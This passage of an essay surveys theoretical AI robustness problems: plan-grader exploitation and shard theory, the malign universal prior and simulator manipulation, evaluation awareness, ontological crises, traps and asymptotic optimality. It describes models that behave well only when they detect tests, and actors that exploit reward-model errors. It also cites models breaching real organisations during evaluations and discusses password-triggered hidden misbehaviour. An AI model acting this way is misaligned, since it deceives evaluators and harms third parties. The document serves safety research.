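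The defender accepted this for self-deception. An AI that values real money and considers tampering with its own mind will foresee that it would have no money afterwards, and will reject the plan. But any agent clever enough to think of opening a print shop is also clever enough to think of counterfeiting. If it values counterfeit notes as highly as real ones, it can print them without deceiving itself, so it doesn't have the same reason to reject the plan.

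They eventually agreed on the crux, which was whether an agent chooses its plans by their scores. To pin this down, the defender described an agent with a detailed model of the world that picks a possible future *h*, including its own next action, with probability

$$P(h)=\frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'}e^{U(h')/T}}$$

*U*(*h*) is the future's score, and *T* is a small number that controls how strongly the agent prefers high scores. Suppose one future in a million has a mistaken score of 3 and the rest score 1. If *T* is 1, the agent picks the mistaken one about seven times in a million. If *T* is 0.1, it picks it 99.8 per cent of the time.

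The sceptic first replied that no real agent could work this way, because it would have to score every possible future before picking one. A more realistic agent learns to propose plans like those that worked before, then picks the best of a limited number. For comparison, suppose someone generates 10,000 pictures with a program trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five that an unreliable face detector rates highest. The sceptic was willing to bet that all five would be faces. The detector would rate some meaningless patterns higher, but the generator almost never produces them.

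The defender answered that a suitable model of the world could do the calculation, at least approximately, without scoring each future separately. The sceptic conceded that an agent that really chose this way would need a value function that withstood adversarial inputs, but still thought it was a foolish way to plan.

Both positions fit the calculation about a million plans if we replace the one-in-a-million rate with *q*, the rate at which this particular agent proposes overrated plans. If the agent considers *k* plans, the chance that it carries out an overrated one is at most *kq*. For example, if *q* is one in a billion and the agent considers 10,000 plans, the chance is at most one in 100,000. The sceptic expects *q* to be tiny because training shapes which plans the agent thinks of as well as how it scores them. The defender expects *q* to rise as agents become more inventive. An agent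 that proposes only familiar plans is safer but less useful for problems that nobody has solved.

The defender and the sceptic never settled the case of actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and is trained partly on another network's (the critic's) estimates of how good they are. The defender argued that this training teaches the actor about the critic's errors. If the critic slightly overvalues blue diamonds, the actor may learn to care about blueness and may start painting diamonds when it finds blue paint. The sceptic answered that the actor can only acquire motives from situations it met in training, so it would not have been rewarded into wanting to counterfeit money if it had never done so there.

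Correcting the critic during training may help less than one would hope. The defender imagined that the actor finds a new error in the critic every 100 training steps, and that human feedback takes 50 steps to correct it. The correction fixes the critic, but nothing penalizes the actor's habit of trying strange tricks, which earns reward again when the actor finds the next error. The sceptic thought that training would favour other habits that earn reward more reliably. Researchers could test whether the habit persists by building known errors into a critic and checking whether the actor looks for similar ones in a new environment.

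### Turner's case against grading plans

The sceptic's view owed much to the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes on the forums as TurnTrout. In late 2022 he published several posts against designs that need a robust grader. If an agent searches for the plan that a grader rates most highly, it will find the grader's mistakes, and nobody knows how to make a grader without any. Turner therefore wants designers to avoid building such agents. On his account, known as shard theory, training gives an agent many influences on its decisions, or "shards", each formed by past rewards. A diamond shard makes the agent more likely to choose plans that involve diamonds. The shard may respond wrongly in odd cases, but this does less damage if no part of the agent is searching for them.

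His most detailed example is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which tells a story about how fairly simple training could produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Using diamonds avoids the complexity of human values while still testing whether developers can give an AI a goal they have chosen. In the story, training succeeds if the AI ends up making diamonds instead of pursuing some odd substitute, even if it kills everyone.

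Turner's approach requires reward to be right in the situations the agent goes through in training, until it becomes clever enough to steer its own training. This replaces a requirement that covered every plan the agent might ever consider, which is a much larger set. A critic of the story replied that even this could fail, because people make systematic mistakes when they label what an AI does, and one of those mistakes might be simpler for an AI to represent than the intended goal.

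Soares, writing as So8res, doubted the story for a different reason. Even if the AI acquired a diamond shard, he argued, it would also have other goals that had correlated with diamonds in training, and whatever best satisfied all of its goals together would probably not be diamond. He added that if the method succeeded, we still would not learn, even in theory, how to aim an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. That matters if P5 is true, but someone who cares only about building a safe system could accept Turner's method without this knowledge, provided it worked.

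If Turner is right, P3 no longer requires a flawless value function. His method still works only if training produces the right goals and those goals survive in unfamiliar situations, which are the concerns behind P1 and the feedback asymmetry. The sceptic in the 2023 debate acknowledged this, and said that aligning such an agent might be hard, but not in the way that defeating an adversary is.

### Designs that search for their own errors

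P3 clearly holds for any system whose inputs an adversary can choose and test, and for an agent that carries out the plan with the highest learned score in a wide search. The exemption for language models was about models that only predict text, so it would not cover a program that generates thousands of plans with a language model and runs the one that a scoring model rates highest. There, *k* is the number of plans, and the language model determines *q*.

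Training can also search for adversarial inputs. Many methods use one AI system to help train or check another, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates how likely the main system is to exploit its helper for each method. The ratings are subjective but follow from how each method works.

| Method | Main system's incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
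| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the main system | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitator, which consults copies of itself | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit a finished system | Medium | Low to medium |

A system that learns from a reward model gets more reward when it finds an error that makes the model score it too highly, so training favours exploiting such errors even if the system never plans. Human feedback can correct the reward model, but the system may find new errors faster than people notice them, or learn to fool the people as well. A system trained only to match demonstrations gains nothing by fooling anyone, but its ability stops at roughly human level. FAR.AI prefers alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable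 helper systems, since years of work on robustness have brought only modest progress.

A system that went through this kind of search during training doesn't necessarily continue it afterwards. Training heavily optimised the language model GPT-3 to predict text accurately, but a participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that GPT-3 doesn't behave as if it wanted easy text to predict. P3 can therefore be true of how developers produce a model without being true of the model's behaviour.

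Developers who discard every system that fails an audit, and train another until one passes, are searching for a system that passes. This search can select a dangerous system that the audit misses, even though auditing tools look safest because the system doesn't learn from their verdicts. In the extreme case where every system they train is dangerous, if the audit misses 1 per cent of them and its misses are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes in 100 attempts.

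## Simulated worlds and unfamiliar ones

The attackers in the Go experiments could control only the positions KataGo faced. An adversary that could control an agent's beliefs about its whole situation might do more damage, because sound planning from false beliefs still leads to the wrong action. P1, the premise that capable agents will face situations nobody foresaw, covers such cases. An agent might conclude that it lives in a simulation and start acting to please the simulators. It might also learn new physics and find that its goal refers to things that don't exist.

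### How AIXI could come to believe in simulators

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in other possible universes could control a large share of the universal prior, the starting weights that AIXI gives to programs. AIXI's hypotheses include short programs that compute entire universes in which intelligent life evolves, so this matters even if the beings don't exist.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with an agent that must predict what a particular person will type next. The prior ignores how long a program runs, and the universe's initial state was simpler than Earth's current state. A program that computes the universe from the start and reads off the person's keystrokes may therefore be shorter than one that describes Earth today. Another possible program computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and reads off the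 keystrokes in their simulation.

Such a detour can make a program shorter. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command that runs it. The command takes 40 letters and can save thousands.

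The full argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs compute universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of these civilisations gain a lot of computing power and want influence in other universes.
3. They work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and they simulate what those agents observe.
4. They write the simulated observations in a part of their own universe that a short program could pick out.
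5. The simulation matches the agent's real observations until an important decision, and then departs from them in a way that rewards the action the simulators want.

For the first step, Xu looks at the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 more could specify a rule for reading out one cell, for a total of about 16. Xu thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe observations that single out an important decision made with this prior. Nobody has shown that an 8-byte pattern produces intelligence, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, describing the simulators' universe would still take far less than a million bytes.

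The fourth step depends on how AIXI states its hypotheses. Scientists call a theory simple when it has simple equations for particles or fields. AIXI needs a program that prints its own observations, and Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a theory of the colour values on someone's retina would be very complicated. The program has to contain the laws of physics plus a "bridge rule", which locates the agent in the universe and translates the physics into, say, the pixels of its camera. According to Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, such an agent starts out finding it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, so its bridge rule has to exclude all the clumps of dust. The bridge rule can be shorter if the agent is in a simulation, because simulators would only bother to simulate agents that make important decisions,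 and they can write the results somewhere easy to find.

If two programs have both predicted every observation so far, their odds depend only on their lengths:

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})}=2^{\,\ell_{\text{real}}-\ell_{\text{sim}}}$$

In an invented example, the honest program might need 300 bits for physics and 700 for its bridge rule, while the simulators' program needs 400 bits for their universe and 570 to find their message. The simulators' program is 30 bits shorter, so AIXI assigns a simulation about a billion times the probability of the real world. Xu's rough estimates allow for an advantage of this size. The simulators might care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, and concentrating their efforts on those would gain them 30 to 40 bits.

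In the version by Kosoy and Appel, a superintelligent AI called Kappa considers whether it is being simulated by Mu, an agent in a hypothetical universe. Kappa becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is, and takes an irreversible action in Mu's favour. The scenario requires Kappa to predict what Mu wants. Kosoy calls the necessary theory "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations would care about.

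Kosoy doesn't think the danger is limited to AIXI. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she tells a story about wizards who summon a godlike being, the Holy One, to repair their world. The being easily understands the world's laws but can't explain why it is the Holy One instead of a milkmaid. A simulation would explain this, because simulators would be most interested in whoever had the most power. Kosoy argues that to reason this way, an agent needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about its own observations, and enough intelligence to work out the metacosmology. A milkmaid in the same world would find the argument less convincing, so an AI's human supervisors might not share its belief that it is in a simulation.

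Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, relies on the number of simulations instead of program length. He considers an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want and identifies its programmers as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence ran a million copies of this AI, each copy would probably be right to think that the superintelligence was causing the keystrokes. The original can't tell itself from the copies, so it would reach the same conclusion and might start doing what the superintelligence wants. Yudkowsky expects this by default if the AI reasons about the causes of its observations, believes that distant superintelligences would want to influence it, and has goals that depend on who or what caused its observations.

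### When the agent would comply

An agent doesn't have to be confident that it is in a simulation before the possibility changes what it does. Let *p* be the probability that it gives to a simulation in which a certain action earns an extra reward *R*. If the world is real, the same action costs it *C*. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the action when

$$pR>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p>\frac{C}{R+C}$$

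Suppose *p* is 0.01, *R* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 4.95, so the agent complies even though it is 99 per cent sure that the world is real. With the same *R* and *C*, it would comply for any *p* above about 0.5 per cent.

Designers could limit the reward that any environment can give, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure of intelligence. If the simulators could offer at most 100 in this example, the expected gain would fall to 1 and the agent would refuse. The limit works best when the agent would lose a lot of reward by complying. If it would lose the whole 100 in the real world, it would refuse any offer unless it thought a simulation was more likely than not. But if it would lose only 0.5, an offer of 100 could still persuade it when the probability of a simulation was about 0.5 per cent. The agent's estimate of *C* also counts only lost reward,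 which may leave out much of the harm to people.

Capping rewards does almost nothing if the agent thinks it is a billion times more likely to be in a simulation than not, because it would then risk a loss of 100 for any gain above a ten-millionth. A cap therefore protects against simulators who offer enormous bribes, but not against simulators who can make themselves the most probable explanation.

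Different simulators might also want different things. Suppose the agent has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> of being in a simulation that offers *R*<sub>1</sub> for an action, and probability *p*<sub>2</sub> of being in one that offers *R*<sub>2</sub> for refusing. It complies only if *p*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *p*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> plus the expected loss in the real world. Xu doubts that such offers would cancel out, because a civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than a rival's has about a thousand times that rival's influence. Even if 100 civilisations had equal influence, they could agree to each intervene 1 per cent of the time and share the gains fairly.

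### Could simulators do it, and would the agent learn better?

Running the simulations would take computing power that the simulators could use for other things they value. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes the simulators might influence is large. But the amount would rise steeply if an agent's decision depended on precise historical details, since the simulation would have to reproduce them all.

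Critics have also raised the more basic objection that the simulators, who live inside a computation, can't see which part of it the program prints and so don't know where to write their message. Christiano answered that they could try many likely places using few resources. Only a tiny fraction of the programs that compute their universe would print any of these messages, but the fraction of programs computing our universe that would print the pixels of one particular camera is also tiny. The argument depends on how these two fractions compare, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

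Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs long rejected Christiano's malign prior argument. He thought that if the universal prior is a correct way to reason and gives serious weight to simulators, we should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly accepts the argument, because the prior doesn't account for the fact that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it. A predictor using the prior would assign a low probability to being inside a robot, which could lead it to strange explanations of why it is there. Wyeth compares the argument to that of someone who thinks it so unlikely that he is a conscious being rather than a rock that a conscious creator must have wanted him to exist.

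He still lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly quickly, because a program needs extra bits to point to a very late moment. The inhabitants must have plenty of computing power and care a lot about other universes. The agent must also be able to predict what they want. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

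Another objection is that the agent should learn from experience. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* pointed out that, given enough data, a predictor with the universal prior does as well as the best computable predictor in any computable world. Simulators who give false predictions lose weight, so they eventually lose their influence. Christiano answered that they could predict honestly for as long as necessary and deceive the agent only on an important decision for which it gets no feedback. The reviewer had already noted that the guarantee can fail for AIXI, because AIXI's own actions affect what it observes next.

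In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai describes simulators who could keep their influence even as the agent learned. They run a trillion copies of the agent's world, interfere with some, then discard those and start again from a copy they haven't touched. At every moment, most of the agent's probability is on copies that have matched the real world so far. Wyeth replies that each hypothesis must also specify when the interference will happen. Programs of *n* bits or fewer can pick out fewer than 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> moments in total, so easily described moments eventually become rare and the agent should learn that nobody is going to interfere. But he concedes that this may take many years, and the agent may make its most important decisions before then.

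Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether learning is the right remedy for an AI's false belief that it is in a simulation. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano wrote that an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should learn the general lesson that it isn't. If it made only a few such mistakes, people could correct them, provided that a few simultaneous mistakes couldn't do serious damage. Yudkowsky asked whether the belief would be a mistake. If a superintelligence ran a million simulated copies of the AI, most of the agents with that belief would be correct, so a method that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place.

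These answers leave P2 as the main reason to worry about simulators, because a limit on the total number of errors does not prevent a single error from leading to an irreversible decision.

### What changes when nobody has the universal prior

No machine can compute the universal prior, so the argument could fail for every system anyone might build. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* thinks everything depends on how an agent is supposed to access an uncomputable prior and what sort of approximation it uses. Xu also puts limited weight on the practical danger, because the prior is so hard to approximate. The idea still influences work on real systems, though. Sterkenburg (2026) observes that researchers regularly propose prediction with a universal prior as part of the explanation for why deep learning works.

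Limiting the length and running time of the programs gives a prior that a computer could in principle use. A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers this version, which still limits total prediction errors compared with any efficient program in the class. It would exclude most programs that have to compute a whole civilisation before they predict anything. Another commenter replied that it would also exclude our own universe, since fully simulating physics takes immense computation. The best remaining predictor might then be another efficient learning program, possibly with its own goals. The limit on total errors wouldn't prevent that program from making one false prediction at a carefully chosen time.

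Christiano himself doubts that simulators would have much influence in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor should already be about as smart as its resources allow, so one that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using those resources poorly. Kosoy disagrees because an AI could reason about simulators without running them, just as people discuss superintelligences without being able to build one.

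To stop an AI from reasoning about simulators, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes that the first advanced AI shouldn't think about aliens at all, because no known task for a limited AI requires it. This is difficult because a capable AI would naturally consider aliens, for example when asked why astronomers have found no signs of extraterrestrial life. Christiano thinks it is futile to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from imagining a scenario that humans can imagine, though he is much more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm.

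Kosoy and Appel would instead remove the bridge rule that gives simulators their advantage. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, their theory of an agent that is part of the physical world, a hypothesis describes the state of the universe and the results of computations together. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. The agent then locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's source code. Since no hypothesis needs a separate rule for the agent's camera, simulators can't gain by offering a shorter one.

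The change also corrects a more ordinary problem. AIXI would be quite uncertain about what happens after someone throws a towel over its camera. This is because "everything continues as usual until all the camera's pixels go black, and then something else happens" is a fairly short program for AIXI, since it refers directly to what AIXI observes. A physicalist agent doesn't regard itself as inherently special, according to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), so it has no reason to think that a towel could alter the laws of physics.

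Kosoy claims only that this approach reduces the threat. She hopes it will make confidence thresholds practical, so that an agent could ask for help whenever hypotheses above a certain probability disagreed about what to do. In the invented example with a 30-bit gap, the true hypothesis has a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that set its threshold low enough to include that hypothesis would also have to consider countless absurd ones, and would constantly ask for help. Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but thinks they could keep others, such as their ability to concentrate on important decisions. Kosoy and Appel had proved basic mathematical properties of their theory but had not proved better regret bounds. Their original version placed odd constraints on what an agent could value, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*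 offers new definitions that remove the most serious one.

### Models that think someone is testing them

Developers already face a milder form of this problem, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental run. They also found evidence that it affected behaviour, since models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not.

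A simple calculation shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can undermine testing. Let *q* be the probability the model assigns to being in a test. Suppose misconduct would raise its reward by *G* in real use and lower it by *L* in a test. If the model maximises expected reward, it misbehaves when (1 − *q*)*G* exceeds *qL*. With *G* = 5 and *L* = 20, it misbehaves whenever *q* is below 0.2. A model with a *q* of 0.9 in tests and 0.05 in real use would therefore pass every test and misbehave at every opportunity in real use. Actual models may not calculate anything like this. They may have learned to behave better in settings that look like tests, but their test results would be misleading either way.

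This supports P4, the premise that tests can't provide assurance about unforeseen situations. Adding more tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently in all of them than it does in real use. However, the developers run the simulation in this case, so they can make it more realistic. They can also watch the model in real use. Neither approach requires a theory of ideal agents.

The opposite mistake is to take the real world for a test. A model in a cybersecurity exercise might attack a real company's computers because it believes they belong to the exercise. The calculation is the same as for the agent that believes in simulators, with *R* as the score for a successful attack and *C* as the penalty the model assigns to harming a real company. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It is unclear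 from the breaches alone whether a model mistook its targets for part of the exercise or recognised them as real and attacked anyway. Preventing the mistake requires better evidence about where the model is, or a rule that it should treat every system as real until it has permission to do otherwise, whereas preventing a knowing attack requires different values or stricter controls.

### Goals that refer to things that don't exist

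An agent can also have accurate evidence about where it is and still not know what its goal requires there. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its predictions improve, but its goal is stated in terms that its new model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world.

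AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to the rewards it receives, and these stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for them.

His own approach is to translate the goal. Call the old set of states *O*<sub>0</sub> and the new one *O*<sub>1</sub>. He looks for a map φ that takes each new state *s* to the old states *t* that it most resembles, with probabilities if the match is unclear. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

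$$U_1(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

De Blanc finds φ by comparing the two models' predictions. He translates a state in the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what happens if the agent moves, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. He adds up all the mismatches and has a computer search for the pair of maps, one each way, that minimizes the total.

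In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was roughly as follows.

| New position | Old position it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal had been old position 3 |
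|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc doesn't consider. Old position 3 was both the third from the left and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the map matches old position 3 to the one next to the right end. Someone who had wanted the third position from the left would be disappointed, and neither corridor's structure could have shown which description mattered.

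De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical when there are many. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. The corridor is an easy case because the two models have almost the same structure, whereas classical and quantum physics differ far more.

Kosoy considers another way to connect a goal about the world to an agent that only has observations. The designers could score each sequence of observations *o* by the expected value of the world *w* given those observations, *U*′(*o*) = E[*U*(*w*) | *o*]. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she objects that this average mixes different possible universes. Suppose an agent's goal is that nobody has malaria, and it sees clean reports from every clinic. It assigns 99 per cent probability to a world where nobody is ill and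 1 per cent to a world where everyone is ill and the reports are false. If the first world is worth 1 and the second 0, the agent's score is 0.99, even if the reports are in fact false. A guarantee of a high score therefore does not ensure that the agent will do well in the world it is actually in.

Kosoy and Appel point out that translation rules also bring back the simulation problem. If every hypothesis about physics comes with its own rule for finding, say, paperclips, simulators can offer a hypothesis with a shorter rule. They propose attaching value to computations instead. An agent that wants diamonds would value the physical processes that carry out the calculations in whatever physics its designers used to define "diamond". If it later adopted a deeper theory, it would ask whether the world still carried out those calculations, and its goal wouldn't need translation.

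This is an advantage over rewriting the goal each time the agent changes its mind about physics. But designers have to express what they want as a computation and choose the right one, which is much easier to imagine for diamonds than for human welfare. The theory also makes a substantial philosophical assumption that value lies in computations and not in what performs them. A person who cares whether a friend is made of flesh or software would not accept it.

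### Novelty that nobody can describe

A theory can cover situations that nobody has listed. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even applies to numbers no one will ever write down. AIXI's prior similarly covers unlisted situations, because it includes every computable world from the start. AIXI therefore never has to invent a hypothesis, and nothing in a computable world is entirely new to it.

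An agent with limited computing power can consider only some of the possible theories about its world. Suppose it gives one theory a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, which leaves nothing for a third that it hasn't thought of. If it later adds the third theory with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the old probability by a number. The designers could reserve 5 per cent for "something else", but "something else" makes no predictions, so the agent can't calculate how well it fits what it has seen.

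The agent could still notice that its known theories are doing badly. If all of them gave the latest observations a probability of less than one in a million, it could stop and ask for help without knowing what had gone wrong. This is one way to deal with novelty that nobody can describe, but it works only if the warning comes before the harm and the agent can stop safely. Any long sequence of coin tosses is improbable even under the correct theory, so the agent would need to check whether its observations were more improbable than its theories led it to expect. A simulation that matched the real world perfectly until the decisive moment would give no warning.

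The goal is harder to protect than the predictions. The formula Safe(π, *s*) for every situation *s* can include situations that nobody has imagined, but it guarantees nothing unless someone has defined what "safe" means in them. As a partial answer, de Blanc suggests giving values to some of a model's states and having the agent generalise to the rest. He also suggests studying how people do this, because they go through ontological crises too. Until people understand this better, even an AI that always asked for help might not get a useful answer. If it asked whether deleting one of two identical copies of a person's mind would count as harm, its supervisors would probably disagree.

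## What cannot be guaranteed in every environment

Critics object that the robustness argument demands something impossible, and several mathematical proofs seem to support them. Each proof rules out one precisely stated guarantee. Whether this matters for safety depends on whether a weaker guarantee would be enough for developers.

### Traps

The simplest result involves two environments and one decision. In the first environment of Kosoy's example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, action A leads to a good state and action B to a bad one, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. The second environment swaps the two outcomes. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per turn, the bad state gives 0, and *T* turns remain after the choice.

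Nothing the agent sees before it chooses can tell it which environment it is in. If it picks A with probability *p*, its expected regret is

$$\text{regret}(\pi,E_1)=(1-p)\,T,\qquad \text{regret}(\pi,E_2)=p\,T$$

The agent's regrets in the two environments add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. An agent that always picks A has a regret of *T* in the second environment, and one that tosses a fair coin has *T*/2 in both. No policy can guarantee a regret below *T*/2, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. Learning theorists want regret per turn to shrink towards zero as an agent gains experience, but here it stays at a half or more in at least one environment, however long the agent lives. Both environments are computable, so no agent, including AIXI, can have a useful regret bound over all computable environments.

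Textbook theory avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* why this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm designed for a world where it can undo every mistake may fail catastrophically in ours. Kosoy adds that other agents make traps hard to avoid because they have memories. For example, an AI that has lied to someone can't return to the state before that person heard the lie.

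A better reply is that the proof assumes the agent has no evidence before it acts. Suppose a sign correctly indicates the better action with probability *q* in both environments. An agent that follows the sign has an expected regret of (1 − *q*)*T* in each. If the sign is right 99 per cent of the time and *T* is 1,000, the largest expected regret falls from 500 to 10. A guarantee about irreversible choices therefore has to assume something about what the agent knows beforehand.

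Kosoy wants to supply some of this knowledge in advance. Her proposed "expanding safety envelope" starts from at least one action that designers know to be safe in each state the agent can reach by safe actions. By exploring these actions, the agent may learn that others are safe, then explore those in turn. The guarantee would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover to be safe. An agent that never opens a door it can't safely investigate would have no regret by this standard, even if a fortune was behind it. She warns that an agent considering a rich class of environments can discover safe actions only approximately.

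### Hidden passwords

Learning can take impossibly long even in a world without traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent types an *n*-bit password into a terminal, one bit at a time. The right password takes it to a state where it receives a reward every turn it stays. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and it loses only time.

A failed attempt rules out only one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible passwords. If *n* is 20, there are 1,048,576 passwords, and an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Each attempt takes 20 turns, so the average search takes more than ten million turns. An agent with a lifetime of one million turns has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting in.

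This is a problem for the regret bounds that theorists had hoped to prove. They wanted regret to grow only moderately with how much there is to learn and how long it takes to get from one state to another:

$$\text{regret}\le C\,K^{a}D^{b}\,T^{c},\qquad c<1$$

Here *K* is the length of the environment's shortest description, *D* is the time needed to get between the two states that are farthest apart, *T* is the agent's lifetime, and the other letters are constants. In the password game, *K* and *D* grow roughly in proportion to *n*. Someone who knows the 20 bits can reach the reward from anywhere within a few dozen turns. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords, which reaches about a trillion at 40 bits, so no choice of constants makes the bound hold for every *n*.

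The agent does eventually learn the password, so only a guarantee of learning *quickly* fails. Kosoy also thinks the usual definition of regret is unfair to the agent, because it compares the agent with someone who already knows random bits that nobody could have worked out. She would separate what an agent can learn by finding patterns, such as the fact that the terminal requires a 20-bit password, from what is just chance, such as which password it requires. Trying passwords one after another has no regret compared with the best policy that has to guess the password. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the theory of program length, has tools for making this division, and Kosoy hopes to use them in a new regret bound.

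An agent's failure to guess a password is mostly harmless, but the example is more worrying for safety when the password triggers bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves only after one particular string of 20 random bits, testers who can't look inside the model need about half a million attempts on average to find the string.

### Agents that have to try everything

Since traps make it impossible to keep up with the best policy from the start, theorists have considered a weaker demand called asymptotic optimality. It requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Write *V*<sup>π</sup>(*h*) for the average reward, between 0 and 1, that policy π can expect after history *h*, with later rewards counting for less, and *V*\*(*h*) for the best that any policy could expect. The strong version requires that in every computable environment, with probability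 1,

$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

where *h*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the history before turn *t*. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because no policy would do better from inside the trap.

Even asymptotic optimality is dangerous to ask for. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's expected reward arbitrarily close to the maximum. They prove that for any event, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause the event, undergo it, or find that it has become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated",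 their term for being unable to bring about its own destruction.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps finding itself beside a red button but presses it only five times in its life. Some other computable environment is identical to the real one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so it would have the same experiences in both environments. It would miss the maximum reward forever in the second one, so it can't be asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal everywhere must therefore press the button infinitely often, and the same reasoning applies to any other computable plan that it keeps getting the chance to try.

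The agent will therefore keep trying plans that might destroy it. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each time, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue. The paper includes one author's memory of wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped.

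A weaker version of the demand requires the shortfall to vanish only on average over time. It gives a slightly weaker result, that either the event happens or opportunities for it stop coming up with any regular frequency. The Thompson sampling agent satisfies this version. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a long stretch as if that hypothesis were true. It therefore sometimes acts on a hypothesis under which a fatal plan would work very well.

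The theorem is less alarming than its statement suggests in two respects. It puts no limit on how long the agent can last, so an agent that explores less and less might survive for longer than anyone cares about. It also uses "incapacitated" more broadly than usual, so that a chess program counts as incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the program loses nothing by this. They argue that the inability would matter for an advanced agent in the real world, because so many ordinary abilities also make it possible to harm oneself. On the other hand, the theorem covers any event that the agent's history would reveal, so it applies as much to the agent injuring a person as to the agent destroying itself.

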